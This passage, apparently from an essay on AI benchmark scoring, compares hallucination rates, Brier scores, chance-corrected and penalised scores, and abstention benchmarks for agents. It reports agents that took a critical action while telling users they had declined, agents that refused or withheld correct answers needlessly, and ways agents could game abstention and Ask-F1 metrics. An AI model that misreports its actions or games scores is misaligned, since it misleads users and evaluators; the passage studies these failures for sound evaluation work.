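This formula excludes right answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. For Fable 5.2 that is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%, although it answers only 12 of every 100 questions wrongly. The table shows three possible rates for this model and for the two small models on SimpleQA.

| | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | As a share of right and wrong answers | As a share of everything not right |
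|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 77% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini (SimpleQA) | 21% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (AA-Omniscience) | 12% | 13% | 57% |

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis uses it to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. The table can't be used to rank Fable 5.2 against the other two models because the benchmarks differ, but it shows how far the figures for a single model can diverge.

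Artificial Analysis's rate can get worse as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and skips 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. A new version learns the answers to 20 of the skipped questions and changes nothing else. With 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 skipped, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

A model that knows very little can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The lowest rates on the current version are 4%, for two models in Google's Gemini 4 family, and the next lowest is 8%, for the small model LFM3-1.7B. A program that declined every question would get 0%. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the net score but 15th on hallucination rate. Both rankings can be correct because only the net score rewards knowledge.

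### Asking for a confidence instead of an abstention

A penalty gives the agent two choices, to answer or to abstain. An evaluator can instead ask for an answer together with a probability q that it is right, and score the probability. The most common way to do this is the Brier score:

(q − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An agent that is 70% confident in its answer scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the answer is right and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it is wrong.

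The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

If an agent has a true chance p of being right and reports a probability q, the slope of its expected Brier score with respect to q is 2(q − p). The score is therefore lowest, which is best, when q equals p. An agent with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.30 if it claims certainty, and 0.25 if it reports 50%.

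The Brier score also removes the need to pick a single penalty. A user might act on an answer only if the stated confidence is above a threshold t. For this user, acting on a wrong answer incurs a penalty of t and ignoring a right one incurs a penalty of 1 − t, which is the same ratio as L to 1. The average of this penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. This average still involves a choice, because it gives every threshold equal weight, but each user can apply their own threshold afterwards.

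Scoring only an agent's stated confidence does not reward correct answers. Kalai and colleagues make this criticism of calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual success rates. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error and a perfect Brier score. One remedy is to subtract the Brier score from the usual score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent then does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence, p, in that answer. Its average score is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.01.

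Stated confidence is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and it differed little for many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Some users also ignore a low stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding the answer from these users may be better.

#### How well hedged wording marks errors

Most users see a model's confidence only through wording such as "I think" or "it might be", not as a number. A grader could in principle treat such hedges as a mild form of abstention. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how much information these phrases carry. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version asked which tribe "this chief"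 led.

When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong on 39.1% of complete questions and 52.0% of incomplete ones. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Across both versions of the questions, about 44% of answers were wrong, and a user who threw out every hedged answer would still be left with an error rate of 40%.

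The wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question was missing a detail and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two of the researchers judged the wording, and at first they agreed only moderately. They reread their definitions, scored that part again, and then agreed on every answer. The exact percentages therefore depend on where they drew the line between a hedge and an ordinary statement. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning might have made them more cautious. But a score of 0.56 is far below what a useful warning would need, and a grader that gave credit for hedged wording would be rewarding a habit that is a poor guide to whether the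 answer is right.

### Unstated thresholds and arbitrary penalties

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to normal use, because real users seldom tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. A closed test with suitable scores could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though they consider such harms difficult to assess.

Their results for the small models show that an open rubric can hide how much more one model guesses than another by default. With no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini abstained 24 times as often as o4-mini. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of the questions and o4-mini on 0.4%, and their accuracy was nearly the same. An evaluator therefore needs the closed test to see a model's default behaviour and the open test to see whether instructions can change it. The open test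 is realistic for a company that deploys an agent, because the company can put a threshold in the agent's standing instructions even if its customers never mention one.

The complaint that any particular penalty is arbitrary is harder to answer. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little damage, while a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues give both examples and agree that the harm from an error depends on the context. Their scheme also deducts the same amount for a near miss as for a complete fabrication. The choice of penalty affects rankings too. With closed rubrics and no consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 came last of the four models when there was no penalty for errors and second when each error lost a point.

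Kalai and colleagues argue that grading is objective as long as the question states the confidence threshold, even if that threshold is somewhat arbitrary or random. Stating it makes the test fair to the models, since each one gets the same instruction. But it doesn't tell a buyer which penalty matches their own losses, so results at several penalties are more useful than a result at one.

Leaving out the penalty for wrong answers is also a choice about its size. Right-or-wrong grading sets the penalty, L, at 0, so a model that gives a false elevator capacity scores no lower than one that admits it doesn't know.

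## What a better headline score for interactive agents must do

Benchmarks for agents often mix tasks that end in an answer with tasks that end in an action. A headline score for such a mixture has to deal with lucky guesses, idle passes and harmful mistakes together. It should meet seven requirements:

1. A policy without the tested skill scores about zero. Otherwise readers credit an agent with points that an idle program would also earn.
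2. Guessing gains nothing at the stated stakes. Developers optimise for the headline score, so if a guess can only help, they have a reason to build agents that guess.
3. Tasks with different answer sets are comparable. A right answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence of skill than a correctly changed booking.
4. Abstentions and wrong actions are counted separately. An agent that hands a case back leaves work for a person, while one that cancels the wrong flight also leaves a passenger stranded.
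5. The evaluator runs each task several times and shows whether the results agree. A single run can't distinguish a dependable agent from a lucky one.
6. The score comes with its uncertainty, since many published leads are smaller than the sampling error.
7. A reader can understand it. Someone choosing an agent should be able to compare the score with what happens after the purchase.

The last requirement conflicts with several of the others, because each correction makes a score harder to explain.

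### Two agents with the same pass rate

Suppose a benchmark has 40 yes-or-no tasks, 20 tasks with four options and 40 state-change tasks, where the agent must leave a database in the right state. An agent that does nothing passes four of the state-change tasks, so the no-skill baseline for that group is 10%. Agents C and D attempt every task once. Each corrected score is the pass rate minus the baseline, rescaled. The bottom row weights each group by its number of tasks.

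| | No-skill baseline | C passes | D passes | C corrected | D corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 yes-or-no tasks | 50% | 24 | 34 | 20% | 70% |
| 20 four-option tasks | 25% | 8 | 14 | 20% | 60% |
| 40 state-change tasks | 10% | 28 | 12 | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| All 100 tasks | 29% | 60 | 60 | 38.7% | 48.9% |

Both agents pass 60%, but D leads by about ten points after correction. The correction divides by 1 minus the baseline, so each extra pass counts as 2 (1/0.5) on yes-or-no tasks, 1.33 on four-option tasks and 1.11 on state-change tasks. D has ten more yes-or-no passes than the other agent, six more four-option passes and 16 fewer state-change passes, so its lead is 10 × 2 + 6 × 1.33 − 16 × 1.11 = 10.2 points.

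Those weights make sense for estimating how many of the 100 tasks an agent can do without luck, but they make little sense for a company that needs an agent to change bookings, because the tasks most like its work count least. The correction adjusts only for luck, so somebody has to decide separately how important each group of tasks is. If the company gives the state-change tasks 80% of the weight and the other two groups 10% each, C leads by 57.3% to 30.8%.

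The evaluator could also correct the total once, using the average baseline of 29%. This would give every pass equal weight, but both agents would score 43.7%, hiding the difference between them.

D's overall lead of 10.2 points is also unreliable, because its standard error is about 9.8 points if the results are independent. The differences within the groups are much clearer. D's 25-point lead in pass rate on yes-or-no tasks is 2.6 standard errors, and C's 40-point lead on state-change tasks is 3.9.

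### Where examination formulas fail for agents

To find the chance level of an interactive benchmark, an evaluator has to run unskilled policies and count the tasks they pass. The evaluator can't calculate it from the number of possible outcomes, as an examiner can for a four-option question. If a database has thousands of possible end states and all are equally likely, the chance level is almost zero, yet Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks.

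*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, tested a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script ran ten times on each of ten tasks and averaged 31.31 on the benchmark's composite score. Part of that score came from full marks for completion, because the script always reaches the end of an experiment. An earlier run had shown that random key presses met four criteria too easily, so the developers tightened, replaced or dropped them.

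The choice of unskilled policy matters too. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, scores agents on 37 puzzles played on a grid. A random agent defines 0 and a hand-written solver defines 1:

score = (agent − random) / (solver − random)

Measuring the top of the scale is useful when even an excellent agent can't get full marks. The best of 31 configurations scored 0.447.

A random agent's score is a reasonable zero for a puzzle. In a customer's account, random actions would do damage, so an agent could beat the random one and still be worse than having no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value obtained when nobody deploys an agent, which is a better zero for agents that change things. Suppose an idle agent, which does nothing, passes 38% of a benchmark and a random one passes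 5%. An agent that passes 30% gets a corrected score of 26% if the random agent defines zero and −13% if the idle agent does.

Even a well-chosen baseline can produce a misleading score, because subtracting it assumes that an agent follows the no-skill policy whenever it doesn't know what to do. That assumption is often right for students, who tend to guess when they don't know an answer. But when the baseline is an agent that does nothing, a real agent that doesn't know what to do may violate the assumption by changing the wrong booking.

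Suppose agent C always acts, so it changes the database in the four state-change tasks where it should have left it alone, and it completes 28 of the other 36. The formula still deducts for four idle passes, which C never received, so C's corrected score is 66.7% even though it completed 77.8% of the tasks that required a change. Agent D, which is more cautious, leaves the database alone in the four tasks and completes 8 of the other 36, or 22.2%, which equals its corrected score. The corrected score is accurate for D but too low for C, and it doesn't show that C made four changes it should not have made.

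A score below the baseline is also ambiguous, as the airline results showed, so the evaluator should report separately how often an agent acts correctly and how often it correctly refrains from acting.

### What it means for an agent to abstain

A student abstains by leaving a blank. An agent can hold back at any step, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, match its response to what is missing:

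- If the request lacks a necessary detail, the agent asks for it. An instruction to give Sarah a bonus leaves open which Sarah, how much and why.
- If the agent can't confirm something it relies on, such as whether an earlier payment went through, it makes one further check and hands the case to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- If the next step is a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not approved, the agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

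This kind of pause stops the next step without ending the task, so an agent can abstain and still succeed later. If the agent can't continue at all, it should report that the task is blocked and explain why.

Grading only completed tasks discourages agents from pausing to check or ask. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it, and that extra checks can push an agent past a benchmark's step limit. Yang and colleagues found that in MultiVerse tasks where only the user had a necessary piece of information, agents never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts.

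### Benchmarks that score abstention

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair. The other version differs by a single change, such as a registry entry that contradicts a file, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so agents that always act and agents that always refuse score zero.

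When a task calls for a change, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message refuses or asks for clarification. The two results must match. Stopping without an explanation earns no credit because the user learns nothing from it.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, which is a statistical tie, but their errors were very different:

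| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

A company worried about wrong payments would prefer Opus, while one worried about unanswered requests would prefer Gemini, so a buyer needs both rates as well as the paired score.

In 19.7% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they went ahead without any sign of refusing. They stopped silently in 17.8%. In another 2.6%, they took the critical action but told the user they had declined, which is the most dangerous result because the user has no reason to check. Some models also raised problems too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

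Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their scores don't show how consistently a model performs. When an agent should act, the benchmark checks only whether it went ahead, not whether it did the whole job well.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores the questions themselves. The group took 300 software and database tasks, hid or blurred three to five necessary facts in each, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. They kept a task only if reference models without the tool passed it at most 5% of the time, so guessing the missing facts rarely works. The main score is

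Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a missing fact, and recall is the share of missing facts it obtains. If an agent asks 50 questions and obtains four of five facts, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 on those tasks, 35.6% compared with Claude's 29.9%, but solved only 1.3% of them. Solving a task requires every missing fact, and an agent that has them all still has to write the code. Ask-F1 is therefore useful alongside a pass rate but would replace it poorly.

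### Setting the penalty

*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), a study of when to intervene in an agent's work, includes a scoring rule that an evaluator could adapt. On simulated household tasks, the rule gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for quitting. It deducts 0.01 points for each step and 0.05 for deferring to an expert.

The charge for help changes when an agent should act alone. If quitting is the only alternative, acting is worthwhile when the probability of success, p, is above L/(1 + L). If the agent can instead get help that reliably leads to success, at a cost of c, asking is better whenever 1 − c is greater than p − (1 − p)L, which means

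p < 1 − c/(1 + L)

If the penalty for an error (L) is 1 and the penalty for asking (c) is 0.05, an agent should ask for help unless it is more than 97.5% sure it is right. That may suit a task where an expert is on hand, but so many questions would frustrate a customer who wanted a quick exchange. If c is 0.5, the threshold drops to 75%. An evaluator therefore has to state the penalties for both asking and errors.

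A company can estimate L and c from its own costs. Suppose a completed request saves $5 in staff time, a case handed back saves nothing, and a wrong change costs $15 to repair. If a success earns one point, a point is worth $5, so the penalty for a wrong change, L, is 3. If each question to a customer costs $1 in goodwill, the penalty for asking, c, is 0.2, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

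The penalty can also vary with the action, since a wrong cancellation usually does more harm than a wrong answer about opening hours. An average over many runs can still hide a rare catastrophe, so safety needs a separate limit, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

The size of the penalty can decide which agent looks better. On the state-change tasks, all 12 of agent C's failures were wrong changes. If D had made two wrong changes and handed its other 26 failures back, a penalty of L points per wrong change would give C a score of 28 − 12L and D a score of 12 − 2L. C leads when L is below 1.6. When L is 3, C has −8 points and D has 6, although D passed fewer than half as many of these tasks.

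Telling agents to be careful without giving numbers works less well. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that this lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld correct information when they weren't sure it was sufficient. An agent told only not to guess can't tell whether 80% confidence is enough to answer. It could work this out if the instruction stated the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for factual questions.

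### How agents could exploit credit for abstaining

Any reward for abstaining gives agents another way to score points without skill. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, an agent that abstains on every task scores 75%. Giving 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error creates the same incentives, but that agent then scores zero, so this scale is better for a headline score.

Pairing tasks also limits this kind of exploitation, though not completely. In *AgentAbstain*, an agent that ignores the details and acts with probability q can pass up to q(1 − q) of the pairs, which reaches 25% when q is one half. An evaluator could instead add the success rates on tasks where the agent should act and tasks where it should abstain, then subtract 1. The same agent would then average at most q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0 for any q. On this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 55.9% and Claude Opus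 4.7 would score 55.5%.

Ask-F1 has a different loophole, because it counts every question about a missing fact towards precision, even if the agent already has the answer. The agent that asked 50 questions to obtain four facts could ask 46 more that rephrase its successful ones. This would raise its precision from 8% to 52% and its Ask-F1 from 14.5% to 63%, but the colleague would have to answer almost twice as many questions. Counting only the first question about each fact would prevent this.

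An agent can also refuse without investigating. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores whether the agent established the relevant evidence, whether that evidence concerns the right record, and whether it supports acting or holding back. Under this rule, an agent that declines a refund after reading another customer's booking shouldn't get credit for the refusal.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) offers no reward for abstaining. Its training reward gives up to 1 point for a completed task and up to 0.3 for partial progress. An agent that hands over a solvable task too early loses the completion reward. Agents learn when to stop from separate constraints and from practice on tasks they can't pass. This may work well for training, but a headline score built the same way would again treat a correct refusal as a failure.

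A system can also err by being too cautious, so evaluators need to measure both kinds of error. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that pauses agents before risky steps, using 144 scenarios and seven model families. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. Reporting only the first range would make the software look better than it is, because it also interrupted some legitimate work.

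### The candidates compared

No single candidate meets all seven requirements. In the table, "depends" means that the answer varies with the measures that go into the composite.

| | Pass rate | Pass^k | Chance-corrected score | Penalised score | Brier score | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill scores about zero | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Depends |
| Guessing gains nothing | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Depends |
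| Different answer sets are comparable | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Depends |
| Abstentions and wrong actions are separate | No | No | No | Partly | No | Depends |
| Shows whether repeated runs agree | No | Yes | No | No | No | Depends |
| Uncertainty is easy to show | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Easy to understand | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Pass^k removes most of the gain from random guessing. An agent that flips a coin on yes-or-no questions has a pass^8 of 0.4%. But pass^k doesn't lower the score of an agent that does nothing, and guessing still never scores worse than abstaining.

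The chance-corrected score's two "yes" entries, for skill and comparability, hold only if the evaluator has measured the baseline and if failing agents behave roughly like the no-skill policy. The score also doesn't discourage guessing, because an abstention still counts as a failure.

A penalised score discourages guessing, but the effect of the penalty varies by task. With a penalty of L = 1, a blind guesser averages 0 on yes-or-no questions and −0.5 on four-option questions. An agent that does nothing also still earns points on tasks where the database should end up unchanged, unless the grader requires an explanation. The calculation distinguishes abstentions from errors, but the total combines them.

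An agent that fails every task can still get a perfect Brier score by giving itself a 0% chance of success each time, so the score can't measure success. It is better reported on a separate line, to show whether users can trust an agent's stated confidence.

A composite score could measure every requirement, but its weights reflect decisions that readers rarely see. The combined reliability score from Rabanser and colleagues gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Part of the consistency score rewards an agent for taking similar steps in each run. This is useful to an auditor, but the researchers acknowledge that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work and suggest leaving that part out of the score for such tasks.

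### One number or a short profile

The strongest argument for a single number is that people will use one anyway. Leaderboards have to rank agents, developers need a target, and a buyer has to choose one agent. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests of hallucination have had little effect because they rarely appear on leaderboards, while the main scores continue to reward guessing. They therefore want to change the main scores. Extra lines in a profile could have little effect for the same reason.

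A profile also lets developers advertise only the score that makes their agent look best. If two equally good agents are compared on five independent scores, there is about a 94% chance that each will lead on at least one.

But a single score depends on how its components are weighted, and no set of weights suits everyone. Guo and colleagues propose maximising the value of successful, well-executed work while keeping cost, delay, risk and unreliability within limits. They also give a version that divides this value by penalties for cost, delay and risk, each with an adjustable exponent. If an agent spends exactly its budget, a cost exponent of 1 halves its score, while an exponent of 0 leaves it unchanged. They describe these formulas as tools for particular deployments, not as a universal leaderboard score.

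An average can also hide what an agent is best suited for. In *Agentick*, GPT-5 mini ranked third overall with 0.309 but led on tasks that test adaptation to new rules and conditions. An agent trained from scratch by trial and error ranked fourth overall but led on tasks that involve other agents. *Agentick* reports scores for six categories, so readers can find these strengths.

The best reason to keep the pass rate in such a profile is that readers can use it to calculate other scores. With the passes and baselines for each group, they can calculate the corrected scores of agents C and D. With the number of wrong actions, they can apply their own penalty. But they can't recover 34, 14 and 12 passes from a corrected score of 48.9%. A pass rate also remains comparable with older results if the tasks and grader have not changed.

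A short profile could contain:

- the pass rate for each group of tasks, with its margin of error and the measured no-skill baseline beside it
- pass^k for a stated k
- the shares of runs that ended in an abstention and in a wrong action, with serious harm listed separately
- the penalised score at two or three stated penalties
- the average cost of a run

The profile should also name the harness. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results from at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points, larger than many of the score differences people attribute to the models themselves.

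Benchmark designers can limit selective advertising by fixing the lines and their order before they see any results. If a leaderboard must rank agents, a penalised score with a published penalty is a better basis than the pass rate, because it doesn't reward guesses that are likely to do harm. A company with its own estimates of L and c can calculate a single number for its own work, and that number may well rank the agents differently.
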